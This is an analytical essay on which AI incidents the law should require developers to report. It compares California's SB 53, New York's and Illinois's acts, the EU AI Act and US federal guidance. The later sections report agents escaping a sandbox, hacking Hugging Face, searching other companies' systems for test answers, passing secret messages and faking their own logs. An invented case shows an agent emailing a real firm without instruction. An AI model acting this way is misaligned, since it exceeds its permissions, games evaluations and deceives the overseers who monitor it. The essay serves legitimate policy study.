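# Should law fix which AI incidents must be reported? Binding definitions when developers disagree about the threshold

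## What a reporting duty is and where the dispute lies

An incident reporting duty is a legal obligation to tell a public authority when certain things go wrong. Airlines, hospitals and makers of medical devices have long had such duties, but they are new to AI developers. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), at the end of November 2026 California and the European Union already required the largest developers to report certain failures of their models, New York and Illinois were due to follow at the beginning of 2027, and no US federal law clearly required such reporting.

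People often confuse incident reporting with information sharing and incident response. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, distinguishes the three. Information sharing is continuous, runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident response means containing the damage. A report formally notifies an authority that a specific event has occurred and that it meets criteria written down beforehand, and nearly all the dispute is about those criteria.

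In an invented case, a developer is testing a new model on office work. The developer gives the model an email account inside a mock-up of a company's systems and asks it to get quotes for shipping a pallet of machine parts. The mock-up fails to load. The model finds the address of a real freight company on the web and sends it forty messages, some of them asking the company to hold space on a ship. A puzzled clerk answers two and deletes the rest. Nobody is harmed, and the only loss is half an hour of the clerk's time. Nine days later, an engineer at the developer reads the logs.

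In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) describes a test in which an Anthropic model could not load a practice government form and instead filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the live State Department site.

Whether the developer must tell anyone about the forty messages depends on whom the rule covers, who receives the reports, what kind of event starts the duty (the trigger), how severe or certain that event must be (the threshold), how soon the report is due, and what happens to a developer that doesn't report.

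### The parts of the duty

Most AI reporting rules bind only frontier developers, meaning companies that train general-purpose models using the most computation. The laws set different thresholds, usually based on the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, a study that California's governor requested, give 10²⁵ operations for the EU's AI Act and 10²⁶ for a since-rescinded order of President Biden. A company can estimate this number, unlike its user count, before training starts, so it knows early whether the law covers it. But compute is only a proxy for danger. If a small firm had been testing an agent built on a freely downloadable model, the clerk would have received the same forty messages, but no one would have had to report them. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond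 Frontier Models*, want reporting to cover such systems, and cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads.

A rule can also invite reports from people it does not require to report. Bommasani and colleagues favour mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by users. Voluntary reporting would matter a good deal in the freight case, because for nine days only the clerk knows that anything odd has happened.

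An incident report may go to a regulator that can impose fines, an agency that can't, or the injured party, and cybersecurity law has examples of each. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, noted in a 2024 proposed rule that reporting regimes focused on national security almost always send reports to a federal agency, while those focused on privacy often require notice to the affected individual. Under a privacy-style rule, the developer would have to notify only the freight company's customers, and only if their personal data had leaked.

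What a reporting duty covers depends mostly on its trigger. Some triggers are based on harm. The OECD's definition of an AI incident, in *Name it to tame it*, covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. The forty unwanted emails in the freight case are none of these, unless the clerk's lost half hour counts as harm. Other triggers are based on loss of control. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), guidance from the US federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a control incident as "significant uninstructed actions" by an AI agent that compromise the limits its operator set, whether or not they affect outsiders ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI). The agencies' examples include unauthorised communications with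 external parties, which fits the freight case well.

Small changes of fact can then change how an incident is classified. If a prankster had hidden an instruction on the freight company's web page telling passing AI agents to request quotes, the agencies would consider the model to have followed an instruction, and would not treat the forty messages as primarily a control incident. Whether a model has been deployed can matter as much as its behaviour. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) sets out a legally mandated regime for incidents after deployment, so a model still under test would fall outside it, whatever it did.

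A reporting threshold can concern how severe an incident is or how certain the developer must be about what happened, and the two are easily confused. Severity is the more familiar kind. The federal definition covers "significant" incidents, but the agencies have left a scoring system for severity to future work, so nobody can yet say whether forty messages are significant or whether four would be. Certainty matters because the engineer reading the logs on day nine can tell that the messages were sent outside the company, but not whether the freight company turned away a hospital's shipment to make room for a pallet that didn't exist. A rule that required proof of harm would let the developer stay silent until somebody at the freight company complained. A 2022 US statute on cyberattacks against critical infrastructure instead starts the duty once an organisation "reasonably believes" that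 a qualifying incident has occurred.

A near miss is an event that caused no harm of the listed kind but could readily have done so. What counts as one depends on the trigger, so two people who agree that developers should report near misses may have quite different events in mind. The forty messages are a near miss under a harm trigger, but under the control trigger they are the incident itself, and the near miss would be the version in which a firewall stopped them on the way out. In medicine, the glossary of the World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) defines a near miss as an incident that did not reach the patient. By that standard, a message that a clerk opened and answered is not a near miss.

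Deadlines in the American state laws run from 24 hours to 15 days, but the starting point probably matters more than the length. If the clock starts at discovery, a developer that doesn't read its logs until day nine can still report on time, and one that never reads them never misses the deadline. The length also affects what officials hear. A careful developer with 24 hours to report will file before it knows whether the freight company acted on the messages, while 15 days gives its lawyers time to conclude that the event does not qualify. CISA's approach to cyber incidents is a quick first notice that the company supplements as it learns more. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns against deadlines that assume the developer has finished analyzing the causes.

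The last element of a reporting duty is the penalty for not reporting. In October 2026 a White House task force declared that AI companies must disclose incidents involving their models, but Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* that the statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty. A developer that kept quiet about the freight company would risk the White House's displeasure, which may be enough to make it report, but no stated fine. Under the 2022 cyber statute, by contrast, CISA can demand information, issue a subpoena and refer a refusal to the Attorney General. Companies that do report also take a risk because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor establish what a company knew and when. Some rules therefore include a safe harbour, a promise that a timely and candid report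 will not be used, or not fully used, against the reporter.

### Five kinds of instrument

The same definition can appear in documents with very different legal force. A statute is a law that a legislature passes. A regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. Breaking either carries a legal penalty, and "binding rule" here means either one. Legislatures often set some terms themselves and leave others to an agency. In the 2022 cyber statute, Congress set the deadlines and ordered CISA to decide by regulation which organisations and incidents the duty would cover. The delegated part was substantial, since CISA's proposal covered 316,244 organisations and an estimated 210,525 reports over eleven years.

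Guidance is an authority's published view of good practice or of what a law means. The three agencies' definition of a control incident is guidance and is expressly voluntary. The European Commission's statement that serious incidents under the AI Act include cybersecurity breaches is also guidance, and Fischer and Presta describe it as non-binding.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. Companies, officials and outside experts usually draft it together. Companies choose whether to sign, and those that do can cite it as a way of meeting a broader statutory duty. The EU has such a code for general-purpose models.

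A voluntary pledge has no statute behind it. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete safety improvements at member firms. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that surveys the companies' safety practices, found it unclear how the agreement is implemented and used. Outsiders have little evidence for choosing between these accounts.

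In the freight case, whether a definition is in a statute or in guidance can matter more than its wording. If a legislature copied the federal definition of a control incident into a statute, the developer would have to report the forty messages, assuming they are significant. While the definition remains in guidance, the developer can choose whether to report them.

### What the reports are for

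A threshold is too high or too low only in relation to some purpose, and reporting has at least four.

If the model is still running and writing to strangers, officials may need to act at once, so they need to hear within hours, before anybody understands the cause. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, proposes notice to government within 24 hours of discovery for incidents that threaten national security. It also says that a definition can make responders miss attacks if it is too narrow, waste effort if it is too wide, and lose time deciding whether an event counts if it is too complicated. The need for an urgent response suggests a definition that covers only severe incidents but requires little certainty about them. The forty messages, read in a log nine days after the test ended, would not be severe enough to qualify.

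Learning across firms favors broader reporting, because most of the evidence lies in events that hurt nobody. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses may occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. Nobody knows whether AI failures follow similar proportions. If they do, a system that collects only injuries discards nearly everything it could learn from. CISA took this view of cyber incidents. When companies warned that it would receive too many reports to handle, it replied that it was more concerned about getting too few. The freight case is nearly ideal for learning because it did little damage, the developer has complete logs, and the underlying fault (a model that searches for a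 real target when the fake one breaks) could well turn up in other developers' tests. The deadline for reports like this can be generous, since a good account of causes is worth waiting for.

To be enforceable, a reporting duty must be defined clearly enough that a company can tell beforehand whether an incident counts and an official can prove it afterwards. Wei and Heim find that mandatory reporting in other industries generally applies to serious harms such as deaths and grave injuries. Some evidence suggests that mandates also change conduct. A 2023 study by Kesari, which they cite, found that compulsory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity-theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly by deterring careless practice. Punishing a developer for not reporting forty harmless emails would be harder to defend, unless the rule had plainly named that sort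 of event.

Reports can also inform the public. Customers, insurers, voters and rival developers all have reason to want to know how often models exceed the limits set for them. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from a think tank on AI governance, observes that the public learned of that year's incidents from independent researchers, company announcements, breached companies and government evaluators. For this purpose, how high the threshold is matters less than whether every developer applies the same one. If one company counts the freight messages and another does not, their totals don't show whose models behave better. Someone also has to publish the reports, or at least the totals, which is unnecessary when an official only needs them to handle an emergency.

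These purposes are hard to combine. Wei and Heim note that reporting systems meant for both learning and punishment are rare in practice, because the prospect of a fine discourages the reports that learning depends on. The usual remedy is to have a mandatory channel for severe harm and a voluntary, protected one for the rest. This eases the conflict, but somebody must still decide which events belong in the mandatory channel. Some of the disagreement over thresholds probably arises because people have different purposes in mind and have not said so.

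### The question and the main answers

According to Fischer and Presta, no case so far of an AI agent breaking out of its limits has clearly met the definitions in the American state laws. Some people take that as proof that the definitions are too narrow. Others think the legal duty to report should apply to severe harm, and that cases where a model breaks out but hurts nobody should be handled outside it. The dispute is over whether a public authority should settle the threshold by binding rule while this disagreement lasts.

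One answer is to set a broad definition in law. GovAI recommends that mandatory reporting regimes cover near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, with safe harbours on a trial basis to encourage candour. Such a rule would very likely include the forty messages.

Another approach is to fix a narrow definition by law and widen it with experience. Bommasani and colleagues recommend starting with a tightly defined set of harms, arguing that overly broad criteria elsewhere have made useful reports hard to find among the irrelevant ones. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members would have to report, also wants precise criteria and would leave near misses to voluntary channels.

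The remaining answer is to leave the definition to guidance and practice until people know more. US federal policy on control incidents was roughly in this position in late 2026. Wei and Heim concede that it is still unclear which way of defining a reportable incident suits AI, but they do not argue for waiting, and they warn that vague thresholds help companies dodge their obligations.

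## How the definitions in force are built

Under the American state laws and the EU's AI Act, the duty to report usually begins with harm, such as an injury or a disabled power grid. Under the US federal guidance of October 2026, an incident counts if a model broke its operator's limits, whether or not anyone was harmed. This difference explains much of how the rules vary in practice, though the clauses on testing, timing and penalties also matter. This section starts with California's law because New York and Illinois borrowed its wording.

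### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Frontier developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. In the enacted text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the term has four limbs, and an event need fit only one of them:

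- "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights, if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury as a result.
- "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk."
- "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury."
- A frontier model's use of "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

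The part of the definition that covers weights leaves out most thefts. Weights are the numbers a model learns during training, and anyone with a copy can run the model without its developer's safeguards. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of the world's best model, this part would not require a report until the theft led to a death or an injury. That might happen a year later in another country, with nobody able to connect it to the theft.

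Two parts of the definition depend on the term "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The Legislature excluded risks from information that is already public in much the same form, from lawful federal government activity, and from a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially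 contribute to the harm.

The figures are clear, but how they apply after an incident is less clear. Suppose a model gives a terrorist expert help with a nerve agent that could have killed thousands of people in a railway station, but the ventilation is good and two people die. The state's Attorney General could argue that a catastrophic risk has materialised and that the two deaths are harm resulting from it. The developer's lawyers would reply that the risk was of more than 50 casualties, and that it did not materialise. The lawyers' reading is probably more natural. If they are right, this limb covers only disasters so large that they would be widely known before anyone filed a report.

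The loss-of-control limb requires much less harm. Bodily injury to one person is enough, even if it is minor. But the California Legislature did not define "loss of control". Some engineers would call the forty emails in the freight case a loss of control, and others would call them a bug in the test. Their disagreement would not affect whether the incident had to be reported, because the emails injured nobody. The same would be true if the model had emptied the freight company's bank account, because property damage does not count under this limb and counts under the catastrophe limb only above $1 billion.

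Only the deception part of California's definition requires no harm, so a developer there with a harmless event to report has to fit it into that part. This is difficult because the model must have deceived its developer, not just a customer or a stranger, in order to defeat the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, so the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion apply again. The forty messages do not qualify, because the model hid nothing. If it had deleted the log entries afterwards, the question would be whether tampering with the logs of an office-work test shows an increased risk of mass death. A cautious safety team might well think so, reasoning that a model that hides emails would hide worse things. A company that preferred not to report could disagree without obvious bad faith.

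The exclusion for evaluations covers only those meant to elicit the behaviour in question. Safety researchers often set traps for models, for example by telling a model that they are about to replace it and leaving it a way to interfere. If the model lies in such a test, there is nothing to report. But the exclusion does not apply when a model deceives its developer during a coding benchmark or while helping engineers with their ordinary work. It is less clear whether it applies when a test meant to elicit one kind of deception elicits another. If evaluators want to know whether a model will lie about its scores, and it switches off its own monitoring instead, the developer could argue either way.

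Apart from that exclusion, the definition applies whether or not the developer has released the model. An injury that an unreleased model causes inside the company's laboratory is reportable, and the state's form must include whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Those summaries are about what a model might do, so they could cover some of what the incident definition leaves out, but only where the company has made an assessment.

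Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If it learns that the incident puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. Read literally, the 24-hour deadline applies only once an event is already a critical safety incident, which limits its use as an early warning. A model that has escaped control and is about to injure someone does not meet the loss-of-control part of the definition until the injury happens. Unless the model has also deceived its developer in the way another part of the definition describes, SB 53 would not require the developer to report the danger within 24 hours, though any sensible company would still call the police.

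The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a plain description and whether internal use was involved. Developers can amend it later, and members of the public can file reports too. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but starting on January 1, 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

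California requires anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations to report incidents. Only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue face a stated fine for failing to report. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can bring the civil action. When an incident involves a model trained with less computation, California encourages a report but does not require one, even from a large company.

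Published accounts of SB 53 quote the definition differently, partly because the act contains two versions of it. Some of the differences would change the outcome of a real case. The version in the Business and Professions Code governs what companies must report, while the one in the Labor Code helps determine which employees have whistleblower protection. The Labor Code version covers foundation models generally, including those below the frontier threshold, and counts property damage as well as injury when somebody steals or alters model weights. The bill's history adds to the confusion because the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed a draft that set the catastrophic threshold at more than 100 deaths.

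Other differences look like mistakes. Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* adds loss of property to the loss-of-control part of the definition and leaves out the exclusion for evaluations. Under that wording, the emptied bank account could be reportable, and so could a model's behaviour in a test that the developer's own safety team had designed to provoke it.

### New York and Illinois

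Route Fifty reported in *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) that Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the original text of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act with the wording of the weaker California law, and that legislators then negotiated some tougher terms back in. The New York State Legislature still adopted all four limbs of California's definition verbatim, along with the casualty and damage figures and the exclusion for evaluations. An event that meets the definition in California should therefore meet it in New York, unless the two states' courts interpret the wording differently.

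From January 1, 2027, the New York State Legislature's *Reporting* (2026) gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to support a reasonable belief that one has. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, so a company could plausibly maintain that it had discovered nothing until its investigation finished, an argument that New York's wording makes harder.

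But "reasonable belief" only lowers how certain the developer must be, not how severe the incident must be. A developer has to report within 72 hours if it reasonably believes that a model it lost control of injured a warehouse worker, but it doesn't have to report a near miss, even one it is certain of, unless the model also met the conditions on deception.

New York's reports go to an office within the Department of Financial Services. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger is the same as in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, again only for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The act covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, a limit that excludes few products offered on the internet. It also exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research.

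Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act takes effect on the same day as New York's reporting duty. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely tracking those of the other two states. According to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), reports are due to the state's emergency management agency and its Attorney General within 72 hours, or within 24 hours where there is imminent danger, and fines are capped at the same levels as in New York.

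Illinois also requires an annual outside audit of large developers from January 2028, but this may help incident reporting less than one would hope. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, points out that the auditor checks whether a developer followed the required procedures, not whether its models are safe. The audit covers the act's section on safety frameworks and transparency reports, while the duty to report incidents is in a different section. An auditor could presumably check whether the company followed its own written process for identifying incidents, since that process belongs in the framework, but has no clear mandate to search the logs for events the company should have reported.

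### The EU AI Act

The EU's term is "serious incident". Article 3(49) of the AI Act, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) summarises it, covers an incident or malfunction in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes one of four kinds of harm:

- death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
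- infringement of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Article 3(49) is in most respects much broader than the American definition. A single death is enough whatever the model was doing, so nobody has to decide whether it was out of control. Serious damage to one company's property is also enough, with no billion-dollar minimum. An infringement of rights counts even if it isn't "serious" and causes no physical or financial harm. The infrastructure clause is narrower, because the disruption must be irreversible as well as serious. Read strictly, it would exclude a model that shut down a city's water supply for a day until engineers restored it, unless people fell ill in the meantime. Article 3(49) also has no equivalent of California's provision on deception, so a model that switched off its developer's monitoring and then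 did no damage would fall outside the definition.

Two reporting duties use this definition. One, in Article 73, applies to providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning companies that put such a system on the market or into service under their own name. "High-risk" is the EU's legal category for systems it considers a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers must report an incident to national authorities within 15 days of becoming aware of it. They have 10 days if it may have caused a death, and two days if infringements are widespread or critical infrastructure has suffered serious and irreversible disruption. The first report can be incomplete.

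In draft guidance on Article 73 published in September 2025, the European Commission interpreted "indirectly" broadly. A provider would have to report an AI system's incorrect medical analysis if a doctor made a harmful decision based on it. The Commission treated a loan refusal based on a flawed AI assessment in the same way. The American state laws do not explicitly cover indirect harm, so a developer there has more room to argue that the doctor caused the injury. In October 2025 Latham & Watkins expected a final version of the guidance to apply from 2 August 2026. Neither the consultation draft nor that timetable settles what binds high-risk providers now.

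Article 55 is more likely to affect frontier developers. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", the Act's label for the most capable ones. A model usually qualifies if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, but, according to METR, the EU's AI Office can exempt a model above that line or include one below it. The article requires providers to track serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible corrective measures.

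Article 55 contains no number of days. The EU's Code of Practice supplies one for companies that sign its safety chapter, which include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. A company that declines, as Meta did, has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists the Code's deadlines:

- 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
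- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the exfiltration of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental rights.

The five-day deadline is odd because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four harms in Article 3(49). If the foreign intelligence service copied a signatory's weights, the signatory would, on the face of the Code, have five days to tell the AI Office. In California it would not have to report the theft unless somebody got hurt. It is uncertain how far this part of the Code is legally binding, since the Commission included cybersecurity breaches only in guidance. A company that had not signed the Code could argue that the Act requires nothing until one of the listed harms follows, though it would have to explain why the theft of its weights, its most valuable asset,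 was not serious harm to property.

Like New York's law, the Code does not require certainty before a report. A signatory must report once it reasonably suspects that its model caused a death or a disruption of infrastructure. It must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report, with an analysis of root causes, within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal is not sure that this will hold in practice.

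Whether Article 55 covers testing is less clear. act legal reads the Code's commitments as covering a model's entire lifecycle, before and after release. But METR quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. A developer whose unreleased model misbehaved in a test could argue that it was not yet legally a general-purpose model, so Article 55 did not apply. A regulator could answer that the company accepted lifecycle coverage when it signed the Code. The provisions also do not match, because Article 3(49) refers to an "AI system" while the duty in Article 55 falls on the provider of a model, which is only one component of a system. American developers cannot make the argument about unreleased models, since California's definition of catastrophic risk expressly includes a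 model's development and storage.

The EU's scheme covers near misses only in reports of serious incidents. A signatory's report must include patterns from its monitoring that are reasonably connected to the incident, and these can include data on near misses. A developer whose model had a hundred near misses but no serious incident would not have to report any of them. The AI Office gained power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. The maximum fine under the Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, that is €600 million, several hundred times what California could collect for one violation.

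### The federal guidance and the OECD definition

The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's limits. It contains no list of harms. An agent is a model together with the software that gives it tools and lets it act on its own, and several agents working together count too. "Uninstructed" excludes what the operator told the agent to do and what an attacker induced, as with the prankster's hidden instruction or a backdoor built into the model.

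The operator's limits can be "explicit or implicit", which is probably the most consequential phrase in the definition. The developer in the freight case may never have told the model not to email real companies, because it did not occur to anyone that the model could. Under the guidance, a limit still counts even if nobody wrote it down. The developer will usually have to decide after the event what the implicit limits were.

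The definition applies during development, evaluation and use, with no exception for evaluations meant to provoke the behaviour. Read strictly, it might therefore cover every test in which a safety team succeeds in provoking it, though the word "significant" presumably excludes most of them. NIST, NSA and CISA also distinguish control incidents, in which an AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. An agent that breaks into another company's servers causes both, but one that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves a robot arm when it should not, may cause only a control incident.

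A separate definition covers near misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Because a control incident does not require a victim, a control near-miss can be two steps away from any harm. If an engineer noticed that the freight model had drafted its first message and was about to send it, and stopped the test, that would probably count as a near miss. Neither the state laws nor the EU's Act would require a report of such an event.

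The agencies leave companies to define severity, advising each organisation to establish its own indicators, criteria and severity scores for incidents and near-misses. Two developers could therefore both follow the guidance and still disagree about whether forty emails are significant.

The practices are voluntary. One of them is to notify the government, but a company that doesn't do so faces no penalty under the guidance. The White House task force that demanded disclosure in October 2026 is, as Hoefer describes it, looking at incidents with advanced models in general, including hacks and jailbreaks (where a user tricks a model into ignoring its rules). The agencies' definition would exclude many of those, because somebody told the model what to do. The federal government may therefore end up with two overlapping ideas of what a developer should report.

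Federal guidance could acquire legal force through state law. California's emergency office and its New York counterpart may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their state's own reporting rule if the federal reporting standards are substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that chooses the substitute and then fails to meet it violates state law. The October guidance probably could not qualify as it stands. It is stricter than SB 53 about runaway agents, but it would not treat the case of the terrorist with the nerve agent as a control incident, even if thousands died, because the terrorist was giving the model instructions.

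The OECD's definition is also based on harm. Its list of harms is close to the EU's, but it adds harm to communities and does not require any of the harms to be serious, as the EU does for most of its list. If a warehouse robot bruised somebody's arm, that would be an incident under the OECD's definition but probably not under the EU's. The OECD's definition creates no duty to report, so it has no deadline or penalty. The state laws, the two EU duties and the federal guidance compare as follows.

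| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE) and Illinois (SB 315) | EU, general-purpose models (Article 55 and Code) | EU, high-risk systems (Article 73) | US federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compromised weights, catastrophe, loss of control, or deception of the developer | Identical in New York; closely similar in Illinois | Four kinds of harm; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Four kinds of harm | Significant uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits |
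| Harm required | One death or injury for weights and loss of control; harm from a risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage for catastrophe; none for deception | As in California | One death, other serious harm, or a rights infringement; apparently none for the Code's cybersecurity breaches | One death, other serious harm, or a rights infringement | None |
| Testing and internal use | Covered, except deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it | As in California | Disputable before release: the Code covers the whole lifecycle, but the Act excludes models still in research | Only systems on the market or in service | Covered |
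| Near misses | Not covered, unless they meet the deception limb | As in California | Only as data connected to a serious incident | Not covered | Covered, with a separate definition |
| Clock | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger | 72 hours (in New York, from determination or reasonable belief); 24 hours if there is imminent danger | "Without undue delay"; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code | 2, 10 or 15 days | No legal deadline |
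| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | None |

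## What the definitions catch and miss when applied to real events

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents took many actions nobody had asked for, but as far as anyone knows, they injured no one. The incident is therefore a good test of how much it matters whether a definition is based on harm or on AI systems exceeding their limits.

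### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. To measure this accurately, it had reduced their usual safeguards and confined them to an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents reached the internet anyway, and some that were stuck on a hard test searched other companies' systems for the answers. They ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the intrusion, and agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined in. At least one agent noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was arguably unauthorised.

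Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its timeline, summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, though it did not know whose agent it was. It also told law enforcement, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own network on 19 July. OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face the next day, and notified Hugging Face and the public on 21 July.

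OpenAI had already missed a warning in late May, when one of its teams saw agents leaving messages for each other and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. On 5 July, after the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, the company opened a security incident, fixed the faults it found and restarted the tests. OpenAI says the leaders of that response did not know about the agents' message board or understand what it meant. Outsiders can't check much of this. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated at OpenAI's invitation, but Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that OpenAI limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and that they agreed not to examine how well the company responded.

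Anthropic had just disclosed hacks by its own models when European Commission officials said on 31 July that both it and OpenAI had informed them before going public, as Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. OpenAI learned of its own role on 20 July and announced it on the 21st, so it must have notified the Commission within about a day. An OpenAI spokesperson also told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

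### The California definition

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. He was clearly right on three of the four parts of the law's definition.

OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights, although the agents gained full administrator access to one of its research clusters. If they had copied a model from that cluster, the part of the definition that covers weights would still have applied only if someone had died or been injured.

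The catastrophe provision comes closer to covering the incident because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer's control, both of which the law lists. But Hugging Face's losses were far below the law's thresholds of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

SB 53 does not define loss of control, but few people would deny that OpenAI lost control of these agents. The incident still does not qualify under that category, because nobody was hurt.

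The remaining part of the definition, deception, is the only one that does not require harm. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) splits it into three conditions, and an incident must meet all three.

The model must first have used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round controls or monitoring. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought this arguable. The agents had tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available, and no public evidence showed that they had hidden it. METR and Redwood published better evidence on 26 August. According to Mission Local's summary, the agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems a very clear case of deceiving a developer's monitoring. Snow had given his view on 10 August, before these findings were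 published.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its evaluation to elicit hacking rather than deception, so Arnold and Llerena think this condition is arguably met too. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly and treats the whole exercise as exempt. The statute's wording favours the narrower reading, since it excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". Under the broader reading, a developer could exempt almost anything an agent does during a test, and most of the strange events of 2026 happened during tests.

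The last condition is that the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest to satisfy, because an incident with limited financial harm and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. The state's lawyers could reply that OpenAI itself called the incident a "warning shot" for the world and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. But under the statute, the deception itself must demonstrate the increased risk, and the alarming part of this incident was the hacking. A company could concede that its agents are dangerous hackers and still deny that some faked log entries had made a catastrophe materially more likely.

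Snow's conclusion is probably still right, though less certain than when he gave it. If OpenAI owed California a report, it was due by 4 August, 15 days after the discovery on 20 July. If the sightings in late May counted as discovery, the report was due in mid-June, before the agents had reached Hugging Face. The result would very likely have been the same under New York's and Illinois's laws had they been in effect, but with a shorter deadline.

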